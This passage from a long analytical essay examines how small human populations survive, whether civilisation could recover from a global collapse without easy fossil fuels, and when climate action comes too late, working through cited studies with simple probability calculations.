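- Hunters nearly exterminated the northern elephant seal in the nineteenth century, and it has since recovered to more than 200,000. The genetic reconstruction in *Genomic and fitness consequences of a near-extinction event* fits a bottleneck of about six generations.

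These cases show that recovery or long survival is possible, but not how often it happens, because the living populations that biologists study are all ones that survived. Many others may have fallen to the same numbers and died out unnoticed.

### Were our ancestors once down to 1,280?

If human ancestors had once been very few, that would be more direct evidence. Hu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck*, claimed that between about 930,000 and 813,000 years ago the ancestors of everyone alive today numbered only about 1,280 breeding individuals. They estimated this from the genomes of 3,154 living people. Wherever people's DNA differs, one can count how many carry the newer variant. The tally of these counts, called the site frequency spectrum, depends partly on past population size, because a small population loses many variants by chance. Hu's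 team wrote a program, FitCoal, that searches for the population history that best explains the tally.

Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024) objected in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya* that very different histories can produce almost the same tally. They made up a history with only a mild decline, calculated its tally and gave it to FitCoal, which reported a sharp bottleneck that was not there. Two other methods, which use more of the information in the genomes, recovered roughly the true history. Deng, Nielsen and Song also found it odd that the original signal appeared in African populations but not in others, since the two lines of descent separated less than 100,000 years ago and should share any bottleneck from long before that.

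Other researchers reached similar conclusions with different tests. In *Insufficient evidence for a severe bottleneck in humans*, Cousins and Durvasula (2025) found that a history with the bottleneck fitted the data worse than one without it. In *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure*, Cousins, Scally and Durbin (2025) questioned the assumption that human ancestors formed a single population. In their model, two populations separated about 1.5 million years ago and merged again about 300,000 years ago. One of them contributed about 80 per cent of modern ancestry. They did find a strong bottleneck in that population, but it came just after the separation, more than half a million years before the one Hu reported.

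The original team replied in *Severe bottleneck of ancient Homo populations* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). They used ten billion simulations to compare FitCoal with mushi, the program Deng's group had used to construct their imaginary history. FitCoal matched the simulated tallies almost exactly, while mushi was off by about two orders of magnitude, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Ancient Bottleneck of Homo Populations Shown by High-precision Computation and Fossil Evidence* (2026). When the team simulated data that contained a bottleneck, only FitCoal detected it. They also reported no significant difference between the bottlenecks in African and non-African populations.

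Deng's main complaint was that FitCoal can report a bottleneck that never happened, and showing that it finds real ones does not answer this. But if mushi is as inaccurate as the team claims, it may have distorted his test, so the question remains open.

Even if Hu is right, the human family may not have come close to extinction. In the Natural History Museum's *Human ancestors may have almost died out after ancient population crash*, the palaeoanthropologist Chris Stringer points out that the fossil record has no worldwide gap at that time. Hu's team answered that people then living in Europe and Asia may have left no descendants among us. In that case, other humans might have survived even if our ancestors had died out. The estimate of 1,280 also covers only breeding individuals, so the total population would have been larger. The finding would show that a population of that size could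 last more than 100,000 years, but not that it was likely to.

### Founders and simulated settlements

Small groups of founders have often had large numbers of descendants. A common example is the roughly ten million Ashkenazi Jews alive today, who by one estimate descend from 350 people. *Genome-wide data from medieval German Jews* gives a larger figure, an effective size of about 1,563 for some 20 generations. That is above most of the proposed genetic minimums, so the example is weaker evidence than the estimate of 350 suggests. These founders also lived among much larger populations, with farmers and markets that the survivors of a global collapse might not have.

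Researchers have also simulated isolated groups on spacecraft travelling for many generations. Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi calculated in 2018 that 98 people could complete a journey of 6,300 years if they followed strict rules about who had children with whom. Cameron Smith had recommended between 14,000 and 44,000 people in 2014 for a voyage of only about 150 years. The two results differ by a factor of more than a hundred mainly because Smith wanted a population that would stay healthy and varied even after a disaster, whereas Marin and Beluffi looked for the smallest one that would arrive.

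Studies of Neanderthals are more relevant to survival on Earth. In *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, researchers simulated populations that started with between 50 and 5,000 individuals. At the levels of inbreeding depression measured in modern humans, inbreeding endangered almost none of the populations except those that started with 50. The researchers ran each case only ten times, so they had about a one-in-three chance of missing a 10 per cent risk of extinction. They also thought that inbreeding, Allee effects and chance together might be enough to explain why the Neanderthals disappeared, so a group that is safe from inbreeding can still be in danger.

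### Does every woman need 2.7 children?

People also worry that humanity could die out gradually through low birth rates. Demographers usually say that a population with few early deaths needs 2.1 children per woman to replace itself. *Threshold fertility for the avoidance of extinction under critical conditions* (Cuaresma, Ito and colleagues, 2025) puts the number needed to avoid extinction at 2.7. Fertility is below 2.7 in most developed countries and below 2.1 in all G7 countries.

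Cuaresma and her co-authors model the descendants of one woman. Each woman has a random number of children, drawn from a Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent chance events occur. If the average is two, about 14 per cent of women have none. Boys and girls are equally likely, and in the main case nobody dies before having children. The line ends when a generation contains no males or no females. They conclude that the line is certain to die out if women have fewer than about 2.7 children on average.

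We can find the same number with a short calculation. Suppose a woman's daughters can continue the line only if she also has a son. With an average of *b* children, she has *b*/2 daughters on average, and her chance of having at least one son is 1 − e^(−*b*/2). The average number of daughters who can continue the line is therefore

(*b*/2) × (1 − e^(−*b*/2))

This equals 1 when *b* is 2.7. Below that, the line shrinks on average and eventually ends. The 2.7 figure therefore applies to a family whose members never find a partner outside it. If they can marry into other families, a woman needs only one daughter on average to replace herself, which means two children if nobody dies young. The usual figure of 2.1 is slightly higher because some children die and slightly more boys than girls are born.

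The paper's simulations fit this explanation. Of 100 lines with an average of 2.1 children, 94 died out within 20 generations, but the other six kept growing. Once a line had many members, someone of the opposite sex was nearly always available. The six growing lines are hard to reconcile with the claim that extinction is certain below 2.7. Cuaresma and her co-authors call them exceptions and acknowledge that countries with large populations do not face immediate extinction.

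Most family lines can die out while the population grows. To see why, count only daughters, and suppose that each woman has a Poisson number of them with an average of 1.1. Let *q* be the probability that her line eventually ends. If she has *k* daughters, all their lines must end, which has probability *q*^*k*. Averaging over the possible values of *k* gives

*q* = e^(1.1(*q* − 1))

The solution is about 0.82, so about 82 per cent of lines die out, even though the number of women grows by 10 per cent per generation on average. The few lines that survive grow enough to make up for those that disappear. The probability that ten independent lines all die out is 0.82^10, or about 0.14. For a hundred lines, it is about four in a billion.

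If women have fewer than one daughter on average forever, every family line eventually dies out, however many there are at the start. But a large population takes a long time to disappear. Cuaresma et al. cite a projection that Japan's population will shrink by 31 per cent per generation if its fertility stays below replacement. If the world's population shrank at that rate, it would take about 43 generations, or more than a thousand years, to fall from eight billion to a thousand. Low birth rates would create a point of no return only if something prevented people from having more children throughout that time.

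### Would the survivors of a collapse die out?

In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, Luisa Rodriguez tried to estimate the chance that the survivors of a collapse would die out within about a generation. She left out the chance of a second catastrophe and whether the survivors could rebuild industry. Her conclusions are judgements based on expert interviews, published research and rough calculations.

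| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Her judgement of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure, severe cooling | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Ruined infrastructure, temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, even without damage to infrastructure or the climate. This is far above the 100 to 1,000 people she takes as the genetic minimum, because she expects hunger and natural disasters to kill many of those who survive at first. She notes that a population below that minimum would be at greater risk but not certain to die out.

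Food stocks would give survivors time to learn how to farm, fish and hunt. There would be enough to feed 800,000 people for decades, although much of it would spoil before they could eat it. Between one and two billion people today live by subsistence farming, so many survivors might already have the skills they needed. If the 800,000 were spread evenly over the world in bands of ten, each band would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another.

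However, Rodriguez also gives evidence that a fit and well-equipped group can die in a habitable place. More than a hundred men of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic, in places where the Inuit lived well, because they did not know how to hunt there. Explorers in Australia and Florida starved in country that fed the local people. Rodriguez presents her estimates as a first step, and she spent only about an hour on some of the questions that matter most for the smallest populations, such as how survivors would withstand natural disasters.

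One of her calculations explains why she is fairly optimistic. Suppose the 800,000 survivors live in 80 isolated groups of 10,000, and each group has a 90 per cent chance of dying out. The probability that all of them do is

0.9^80 ≈ 0.0002

or about 1 in 5,000. She considers 90 per cent the highest reasonable figure for a group of that size. If it were 99 per cent, the probability that every group died out would be 45 per cent. The answer therefore depends heavily on whether one group in ten would survive or one in a hundred, and nobody has data that could settle this.

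### When every group faces the same danger

Multiplying the 80 probabilities together is correct only if the groups' fates are independent. Rodriguez acknowledges this and warns that shared causes would make the true risk higher. She thinks independence is a fairly safe assumption with 800,000 survivors, since they would live far apart and have little transport. But a nuclear winter would affect all of them, and they might all be too shocked and distrustful to cooperate.

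The invented cases in the table show how much this matters. In every row, each group has a 90 per cent chance of dying out.

| How the groups' fates are connected | Chance that all 80 die out |
|---|---|
| They are independent | 0.02% |
| There is a 5 per cent chance of a disaster that kills every group, and they are otherwise independent | 5% |
| They live in eight separate regions, and all the groups in a region survive or die together | 43% |
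| Conditions are equally hard everywhere, with even odds that they kill every group or only 80 per cent of groups | 50% |

In the last case, the groups could all die out without anything spreading between them, because everyone lives in the same altered climate and we do not know whether people can survive in it. Rodriguez's 90 per cent could mean that about one group in ten would survive, or it could express our uncertainty about whether any group can. Extinction is very unlikely on the first reading but not on the second.

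The number of survivors can therefore be misleading unless we also know where they live. Rodriguez worries about a case in which all the survivors live in one part of Australia, where a single drought or attack might kill them all. The same number of people spread across several continents would be much safer, as long as each group was large enough to support itself.

Survivors could also affect how likely their groups were to die out together. Groups that avoid one another are less likely to share an epidemic, but small groups that stay isolated become inbred. Geneticists have a rule of thumb that about one migrant per generation is enough to prevent most of the genetic damage from isolation, so groups could exchange a few marriage partners and otherwise keep apart, though this would require some trust. One of Rodriguez's main uncertainties is whether frightened groups would avoid one another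 for so long that each became too small to last.

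## Whether civilisation could recover from collapse

If the survivors of a collapse could never regain industry, their descendants could not deflect an asteroid or cure most diseases, however long the species lasted. Anyone who thinks a good future needs industry would consider that outcome irrecoverable.

Most of the evidence concerns how long recovery would take. The delay might become permanent if survivors lacked fuel, knowledge, crops or a climate that allows farming.

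### Farming began many times, industry once

Many societies took up farming independently, but only one industrialised without copying another. In a 2019 talk, Karim Jebari argued that survivors of a collapse would therefore probably regain farming, but that we have little reason to expect them to regain industry. China and Bengal seem to strengthen his case, because they had most of the conditions often considered necessary, such as capital-intensive manufacturing, but did not industrialise. Jebari concluded that the Industrial Revolution was more of a "lucky shot" than we might think.

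MichaelA (2020), in *Civilization Re-Emerging After a Catastrophic Collapse*, offers a reply he calls very speculative. Farming spread slowly, so several regions had thousands of years to discover it for themselves. Industry spread from Britain to other countries within decades, so they had no time to develop it on their own.

An invented example shows how much this reply weakens the argument. Suppose five regions could industrialise, each would take 1,000 years on average to do so alone, and once one succeeds the others copy it within a century. The chance that none of the other four starts independently during that century is

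e^(−4 × 100/1,000) ≈ 0.67

If industrialising were ten times harder, with an average wait of 10,000 years, the chance would be 0.96. We would therefore expect a single industrial revolution in either case. Someone who gave the two cases even odds, and then learned that industry had arisen only once, should raise the probability of the harder case from 50 to only 59 per cent.

The timing of farming and industry doesn't settle which was harder to develop, either. Humans lived for hundreds of thousands of years without farming, then industrialised within about 10,000 years of adopting it, which suggests that industry was the easier step. But far more people lived in those 10,000 years than before them, so industry may be the harder step if we count lives instead of years. The long wait for farming may also have had little to do with difficulty. According to Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood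 that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?*, the leading explanation is that growing crops required the stable, mild climate that began about 11,700 years ago.

Historians disagree about how lucky Britain was to industrialise, and they cannot settle the question with only one case to study. China under the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127) had blast furnaces, water-powered textile machinery and movable-type printing, and its farm output grew faster than its population. Some scholars think China then, or Rome a thousand years earlier, could have industrialised if events had gone a little differently. Others think Britain needed a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture that rewarded invention.

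Survivors would also know that far more advanced technology is possible, which nobody in Rome or Song China knew. Manheim, replying to MichaelA, argues that earlier societies mainly lacked the awareness that progress in a given area was possible. People who had seen the wreck of an aircraft would know that machines can fly, and unless a collapse destroyed almost all knowledge, their descendants would know it too.

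### How long earlier recoveries took

Archaeologists can estimate how quickly past populations recovered. *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris et al., 2024) combined radiocarbon dates from 16 earlier studies covering the last 30,000 years. More people leave more datable remains, so the number of dates from a period is a rough guide to the size of the population. The study fitted a long-term trend to each region and looked for downturns, when the population fell below that trend. Every region had them. Most lasted between 100 and 500 years, and the longest lasted about 2,000. Populations that had suffered more downturns tended to recover faster from the next one, so a civilisation that has experienced few, like ours, may recover more slowly.

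These figures describe the recovery of population size, not of industry, which none of these populations had. *The characteristic time scale of cultural evolution* (Wand and Hoyer, 2024) is slightly more relevant to rebuilding industry. Wand and Hoyer compared 23 regional histories and found that social complexity typically grew for about 2,500 years before levelling off. This is roughly the time from early farming to an advanced society without industry.

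We can add estimates for the steps on either side. In the Near East, people took about 2,000 years to get from the first attempts at farming to established agriculture. The share of Europeans who worked on farms began to fall around 1500, about 500 years before the continent reached its present wealth. The three steps together take about 5,000 years. But this total is based on the assumption that each step succeeds, so we can't use it to estimate how likely a society is to complete all three.

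### What neighbours contribute

Regional collapses are an uncertain guide to a global one because people elsewhere were always doing better. MichaelA notes that the fall of the Roman Empire was gradual and left many parts of the world unaffected. In *Reweaving Society's Fabric*, Lent writes that people in past collapses could go back to farming or hunting while distant societies carried on as before, but he expects a modern collapse to bring down the whole global system.

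The lack of outside help after a global collapse would matter most for the last step of recovery, industrialising again. China reduced the share of its workers in farming from about 80 to 25 per cent in only 50 years because it could use technology that other countries had already developed. After a global collapse, nobody could sell machines to the survivors or train their engineers. Anyone who uses past collapses to judge future ones, as Kemp (2025) does in *Goliath's Curse*, has to allow for this difference.

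The comparison can also make the future look too bleak. Survivors of a global collapse would have printed books and ruined cities full of steel, which the people who rebuilt after the Bronze Age did not have. No past society had both the advantages and the disadvantages of these survivors, so we cannot tell from history whether a global recovery would be faster or slower than the regional ones.

### Without coal and oil

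The most common argument that a collapse would be permanent is that people have already burned the fuel that was easy to reach. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote *The Knowledge*, a guide to rebuilding technology after a disaster, asked in a 2015 essay whether people could build an industrial civilisation without fossil fuels. He answered "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Could Post-Apocalyptic Humans Reboot Civilization Without Fossil Fuels?* Smelting metal and making glass, concrete and artificial fertiliser all take a lot of heat, most of which now comes from coal, oil and gas.

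Cheap coal also let inventors experiment with inefficient engines. Subrealism's *your species cannot reboot its civilizational OS without fossil fuels* (2016) reprints a passage in which Dartnell wonders whether, without cheap coal, anyone could have afforded to test the first steam engines, which wasted most of their fuel. If people had never worked with those engines, they might never have learned to build better ones.

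Dartnell said in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that easily accessible oil is mostly gone but that plenty of coal still lies close to the surface, for example in China and Russia. His essay imagined a world with no coal within reach, either because the collapse comes one or two centuries from now or because survivors live too far from a surface mine to use it. Rodriguez gives the example of the North Antelope Rochelle mine in the United States, which produced about 100 million tons of coal in 2018, all of it from the surface. That is twice as much as all of Great Britain produced in 1850. The mine's output depends on enormous machines, so the example shows that the coal is there but not that survivors could dig it up at anything like that rate.

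The total amount of fuel remaining is also uncertain. What We Owe the Future's *Climate Change Longtermism* (2023) puts recoverable fossil fuels at between 1 and 3 trillion tonnes of carbon, far less than the 5 or 10 trillion that some earlier work assumed. A smaller supply limits both how much people can warm the planet and how many times they could rebuild. Rodriguez thinks there may be enough for one or a few recoveries, but is much less sure about many. This is one reason the chance of rebuilding might fall each time in the model of repeated collapse.

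Charcoal, made by heating wood with little air, is the obvious substitute for coal. It burns hotter and produces less pollution, and Brazil still uses it to make a good deal of its steel, but it requires a lot of land. A hectare of managed woodland grows enough wood each year to replace roughly two or three tonnes of coal. Replacing Britain's coal in 1850 would therefore have taken about 200,000 square kilometres of woodland, nearly the whole area of the island. Turning the wood into charcoal first would have required even more, because the process wastes much of the wood's energy.

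Survivors would have more room. The world's forests cover about 200 times that area, and Dartnell expects trees to grow back over abandoned farms within a decade or two. Wood is bulky, though, so an industry that depends on it has to stay near forests or rivers. As the population grew, farmers would also want the land back. In England, people had cut down the woods near the towns by the reign of Elizabeth I, and the rising price of firewood encouraged them to turn to coal.

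Water and wind could provide electricity, since a generator needs little more than magnets, copper wire and something to turn it. Rodriguez cites an experiment in which a traditional windmill fitted with a generator produced more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year. That would run a workshop, but the average European uses about 40,000 kilowatt-hours of energy of all kinds a year, so a modern standard of living would take almost one windmill per person. Solar cells would come much later, because they require silicon nearly as pure as that in computer chips, and Dartnell doubts that a society could make it without already having plenty of energy.

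Very high temperatures are the hardest thing to get from electricity. Do the Math's *Shedding our Fossil Fuel Suit* explains that a heater hot enough to melt industrial materials tends to destroy itself, whereas fuel gives off heat by being destroyed. The author admits that this may be oversimplified, and steelmakers do melt scrap with electric arcs today. According to the Long Now Foundation's *how hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch*, Dartnell's best guess is that people would burn wood for heat and use renewable sources for electricity.

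None of this makes industry impossible without coal, but expensive energy could still trap survivors in poverty. A reader of Rodriguez's draft pointed out that costly fuel and minerals might slow economic growth so much that the population grew just as fast. If both grow by half a per cent a year, the average person gets no richer, and few people can be spared from farming to build or invent anything. This is a Malthusian trap, in which extra food goes to feed extra people. Most societies before 1800 seem to have been in one. The trap would be permanent only if every group of survivors kept having enough children to use up every gain, and no run of inventions ever outpaced population growth.

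The philosopher William MacAskill takes the loss of coal seriously in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), but he still expects recovery. According to a reader who quoted his estimates from memory, he gives humanity about a 95 per cent chance of regaining industry with coal and 90 per cent without it. These estimates are MacAskill's judgement and do not come from a model. On these figures, losing the coal would double the chance of failure from 5 to 10 per cent, so half of the danger in a world without coal would come from other causes.

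MacAskill has also proposed buying a coal mine to keep its coal in the ground. *Should we buy coal mines?* examines the plan, mainly for the United States and Australia, where the political and legal barriers seemed lower. Clover (2022), reviewing MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, remarks that many people would find it absurd, or at least too abstract, to give up fossil fuels partly so that survivors of a future collapse can burn them. If the aim is to help survivors, a stockpile of mined coal would be more useful than a closed mine.

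Metals are much less of a worry, because using them does not destroy them. Dartnell points out that even badly rusted steel is a rich ore, so people could still smelt the remains of skyscrapers a thousand years after a collapse. They would also need sulphur to make acids. Miners have taken most of the sulphur in easily accessible volcanic deposits, but people who know enough chemistry can also extract it from pyrite, a common mineral.

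### Forgetting how things work

Survivors would lose modern knowledge completely only if the people who remember it, the books that explain it and the objects that embody it disappeared everywhere, which is hard to imagine. Rodriguez counts about 2.6 million libraries in the world, about 80,000 of them in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Books in dry places can last for centuries.

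Surviving books may not last long enough if recovery takes thousands of years. They would then be useful only if people read, understood and copied them in the first few centuries, while also struggling to feed themselves. Dartnell doubts that ordinary libraries would help beginners much, because most technical books explain how to do things with modern equipment, and survivors would need to know what to build first.

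The right hint could save a recovering society a great deal of time. Dartnell made glass over a weekend from sand, seashells and soda ash, and he thinks the Romans could have built a microscope if someone had told them how. Also learning that invisible organisms cause disease might have spared them centuries of epidemics. He would like people to compile a manual that leads from simple tools to complex ones, and to test it in advance. A realistic test would be hard because a society needs thousands of people and decades to develop.

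People sometimes forget useful skills while examples are in front of them. Rodriguez mentions a community in the Vanuatu archipelago that lost the art of building seaworthy canoes and could no longer leave its island. Builders in Europe neglected concrete for well over a thousand years, although the concrete Pantheon still stood in Rome. Small populations lose skills especially easily, which is called the Tasmanian effect. Most pupils end up slightly worse than their teacher, so a skill improves only if a few surpass him, and a group of fifty is much less likely than a city to include such a pupil.

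The effect weakens as a population grows, so it would only delay recovery unless the population stayed small permanently, which is possible. Michael Geruso and Dean Spears argue in *Depopulation and Longtermism* that populations do not automatically grow and that technical progress depends on having enough people. If survivors had only enough children to replace themselves, they might live comfortably for a very long time while forgetting more than they discovered.

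Survivors might also blame technology for the disaster and refuse to rebuild it. Rodriguez finds it implausible that this would prevent recovery permanently, because every group would have to keep refusing, even though any group that rebuilt technology would gain an advantage over the rest. Nobody could enforce a worldwide ban without using the banned technology.

### Losing crops and animals

Farming depends on plants and animals that people bred over thousands of years. Many commercial crops are hybrids, and seed saved from a hybrid usually gives a poor or uneven harvest. If seed companies disappeared, farmers would need older varieties that breed true. Collections around the world keep such seeds, and Dartnell suggests also storing them in granaries for use after a disaster.

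Livestock are vulnerable because people can eat them. Dartnell mentions an estimate that the animals now alive on farms could feed humanity for at least several months. That might save many lives in a famine, but the survivors would then have no herds left to breed from. If cattle died out, nobody could domesticate them again, because their wild ancestor, the aurochs, is extinct. But the Maya and the Aztecs built cities without cattle or horses, so losing those animals would not rule out civilisation.

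A disease that killed the whole grass family would be far worse, since wheat, rice and maize are all grasses. One reader of Rodriguez's draft thinks that of the early farming civilisations, only the one in the Andes could have arisen without grasses. People would still have potatoes after such a disease. If they lost all their crops but not the wild relatives, they would have to repeat domestication, which took about 2,000 years in the Near East.

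### Soil and climate

Worn-out soil would make recovery harder, but people can restore most of what crops take from it. Manure supplies nitrogen and wood ash supplies potassium. Phosphorus is harder to replace, because much of it washes off fields into rivers. Farmers can get small amounts from crushed bones, and Rodriguez thinks the mineral deposits will last for at least several centuries. Another reader objected that miners take the easiest deposits first, so a society starting again would find phosphorus much more expensive. Neither claims poor soil alone would stop a recovery.

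Climate change is a more serious potential obstacle to recovery, because no group could escape it and nobody without industry could reverse it. Crooked Timber's *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022) quotes MacAskill as writing that warming would harm tropical agriculture, but that temperate regions would suffer less and frozen land further north would become usable. He gives this as a reason to doubt that climate change could cause a collapse. Whether people could rebuild in a hot climate after a collapse is a separate question, because they would lack the irrigation, fertiliser and trade that help rich countries adapt.

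Rodriguez wrote her draft between October 2019 and April 2020 and published it more than two years later, warning that parts of it were probably substantially wrong. She now thinks permanent stagnation is somewhat more likely than when she wrote it. Her main reason is that extreme warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and that temperatures would not return to present levels for hundreds of thousands of years.

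### What a long delay would cost

The draft remains the most detailed estimate of how long recovery would take. Rodriguez assumes that survivors have fallen back to hunting and gathering but would soon farm again if the climate allowed it. Since industry first appeared about 10,000 years after farming, she takes 10,000 years as the average wait for it to return. As a pessimistic alternative, she supposes that only one history in ten would have produced industry as early as ours did, which makes the average wait about 90,000 years.

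She next estimates how much faster or slower things would go the second time:

| What would be different | Effect on the speed of recovery |
|---|---|
| Fewer natural resources, but useful ruins | 0.5 to 1.5 times as fast |
| Knowledge in books | 1.1 to 2 times |
| A healthier, faster-growing population | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Distrust of technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

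Multiplying the low figures together gives a recovery at about 3 times the original speed, and multiplying the high figures gives 90 times. The average wait falls from 10,000 years to between 100 and 3,700. In the pessimistic case, it falls to between 1,000 and 33,000 years. Most of the gain comes from institutions and values, such as property rights and respect for the scientific method, and Rodriguez calls her view of these very speculative. Without them, recovery would happen at between about half and nine times the original speed, and the 10,000-year wait would become 1,100 to 18,400 years.

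A delay of that length matters because the survivors would have no protection against a supervolcano or a large asteroid while they waited. Suppose recovery takes *R* years on average, natural extinction takes *E* years on average, and neither becomes more likely as time passes. The chance that recovery comes first is

*E* / (*E* + *R*)

This formula reproduces Rodriguez's results. She uses two rates from Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors, one extinction in 14,000 years and one in 870,000.

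| Average time to recover | Chance of recovering first, if *E* is 14,000 years | If *E* is 870,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 99% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 years | 93% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 years | 58% | 99% |
| 30,000 years | 32% | 97% |
| 300,000 years | 4.5% | 74% |

Rodriguez relies mainly on the right-hand column and puts the chance of recovery between 97 and 99.99 per cent. Both rates are upper limits on the natural risk, so the true chance of surviving natural hazards may be higher. But she leaves out dangers that people would create, such as wars fought with surviving weapons.

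The formula is also based on the assumption that recovery is possible and only a matter of time. If something made recovery impossible, *R* would be infinite and the chance of recovery would be zero, however safe the survivors were from asteroids. If there is a 10 per cent chance that recovery is impossible, the overall chance of recovery cannot be above 90 per cent. Rodriguez's high odds therefore show that natural disasters are unlikely to interrupt a recovery, but not how likely it is that something else would prevent one.

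The climate problem she later worried about could either delay recovery or prevent it, depending on whether humanity survived until farming was possible again. If heat ruled out farming for 300,000 years and then eased, humanity would have a 71 per cent chance of surviving that long at a natural extinction risk of 1 in 870,000 per year. At a risk of 1 in 14,000 per year, the chance would be about one in two billion.

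## Points of no return in the climate

A hot enough climate might keep the survivors of a collapse from farming for a very long time. Climate scientists have also asked when it becomes too late to prevent the warming itself. *The point of no return for climate action* (Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues, 2018) estimates the latest year in which people can start cutting emissions and still have a given chance of meeting a temperature target. For a 67 per cent chance of keeping warming below 2°C in 2100, the estimate was 2035.

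### Where the date 2035 comes from

The calculation needs a way to get from emissions to temperatures. Large climate models are too slow to run millions of times, so Aengenheyster and his co-authors built a small model that imitates them. In its carbon part, about 22 per cent of the carbon dioxide that people emit stays in the air for good, and the rest disappears at three different speeds. In its temperature part, the extra heating in watts per square metre is

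*F* = 1.48 × 5.35 × ln(*C*/278)

Here *C* is the concentration of carbon dioxide in parts per million, and 278 is its preindustrial level. The factor 1.48 roughly accounts for other greenhouse gases and for emissions from sources other than fossil fuels. Random disturbances reproduce the spread in the large models' results, so a single emissions path leads to a range of possible temperatures.

The researchers made up 6,000 emissions paths and ran each one 8,000 times. They then looked for the largest total emissions that left 67 per cent of the runs below 2°C in 2100. This total, the carbon budget, was 424 billion tonnes of carbon from 2015 onwards. (A tonne of carbon makes about 3.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide.)

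To turn the budget into a date, they had to assume how fast people would cut emissions once the cuts began. Until then, emissions grow by 1 per cent a year. Afterwards, the share of energy from renewable sources starts at 14 per cent and rises by two percentage points a year. They mention only this change in the paper's summary, but their equations also include capturing a growing share of the remaining fossil emissions, which starts at zero and rises at the same rate. Emissions reach zero 43 years after the cuts begin.

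We can check the result by hand. If emissions start at about 9.8 billion tonnes of carbon in 2015 and grow by 1 per cent a year, they add up to about 217 billion tonnes by 2035. The 43 years of cuts add another 207 billion, for a total of 424 billion. If the renewable share rose without any carbon capture, the same arithmetic would put the latest start at about 2029.

The table shows some of the paper's other dates. Those in brackets apply if people also remove large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air later in the century.

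| What people do once they start | Below 2°C, 67% chance | Below 2°C, 95% chance | Below 1.5°C, 67% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise both shares by 2 points a year | 2035 (2042) | 2022 (2030) | 2018 (2026) |
| Raise both shares by 5 points a year | 2045 (2052) | 2032 (2039) | 2027 (2036) |
| Stop all emissions at once | 2051 (2058) | 2038 (2046) | 2034 (2042) |

With the slowest emissions cuts and no carbon removal, the deadline for acting to meet the 2°C target depends on how much risk of missing it people accept. The deadline is 2035 for a one-in-three risk, but it was 2022 for a one-in-twenty risk. Thomas Stocker calculated in 2013 that the target would be out of reach after 2017, but he assumed that emissions would fall by 5 per cent a year and left out both uncertainty and carbon removal.

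Moving the date from 2035 to 2042 depends on removing about 65 billion tonnes of carbon between 2061 and 2100. A government that relies on the later date is therefore counting on people decades from now to do something nobody has yet done on that scale.

Starting the slowest cuts in 2040 instead of 2035 lowers the chance of keeping warming below 2°C by 20 percentage points, to 47 per cent. That is a large drop, but nothing sudden happens in 2035, and cutting emissions remains worthwhile.

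The date is also imprecise. When the researchers changed the strength of the heating effect by up to a tenth, the last date for stopping all emissions at once moved by six to eight years. They warn that their dates may be slightly too optimistic, partly because they allow the temperature to exceed the target before 2100. Governments have to decide even earlier, because climate measures take time to plan and prepare, as an expert quoted in Science Media Center's *Klimawandel* pointed out. The expert also said that a badly chosen measure can make later cuts harder.

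### How the deadline has moved since

The world has roughly followed the path that the 2018 paper assumed for the period before climate action begins. Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables* (2026) reports that fossil emissions grew by 0.9 per cent a year over the past decade. Researchers expect them to fall by 0.4 per cent in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, partly because of solar and wind power and partly because the war in Iran raised oil prices. One researcher expects a rebound when the oil market settles. Total emissions, which include those from clearing forests, are still rising.

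Estimates of the carbon budget have shrunk. The 2018 paper put the budget for an even chance of staying below 2°C at 492 billion tonnes of carbon from 2015. People had emitted roughly 110 billion of that by the end of 2025, which would leave about 380 billion. Open Climate Data's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2026) gives only 290 billion, which also has to cover emissions from forest clearing. If we put the new budget into the old calculation and count only fossil emissions, the latest start for an even chance moves from 2040 to about 2034. Counting forest clearing would make it earlier still.

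Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) describes a United Nations report, *The Point of Return*, which finds that the world can no longer avoid exceeding 1.5°C by more than 0.1°C. Under current policies, warming would reach about 2.8°C by 2100. But the report also sets out a path on which warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C around the middle of the century and has about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100.

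That path would be very hard to follow. According to Geo News' *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026), emissions would have to fall by 6 per cent every year until 2035. People would also have to remove about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century and store it permanently, and nobody knows whether they can. Every five years of emissions at the current level raise the peak by about 0.1°C. Efforts to limit warming therefore remain worthwhile after a target is missed, because they can still prevent the next tenth of a degree.

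### Why cooling may not undo the damage

Returning to 1.5°C of warming after exceeding it would not necessarily restore everything people had lost. A tipping element is a large part of the climate system, such as an ice sheet or a rainforest, that can change state once warming passes a critical level. Many tipping elements show hysteresis, meaning that reversing the change requires a lower temperature than the one that triggered it.

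As a simplified example, suppose ice builds up where the average surface air temperature is below 0°C and melts where it is above, and that the air cools by 6°C for every kilometre of height. The top of an ice sheet one kilometre thick is then 6°C colder than bare ground would be, so the sheet survives until the temperature at ground level passes 6°C. As it melts, its surface sinks into warmer air and melts faster. Once the ice has gone, cooling the ground to 5°C won't bring it back, because new ice can form only when the bare ground is below 0°C.

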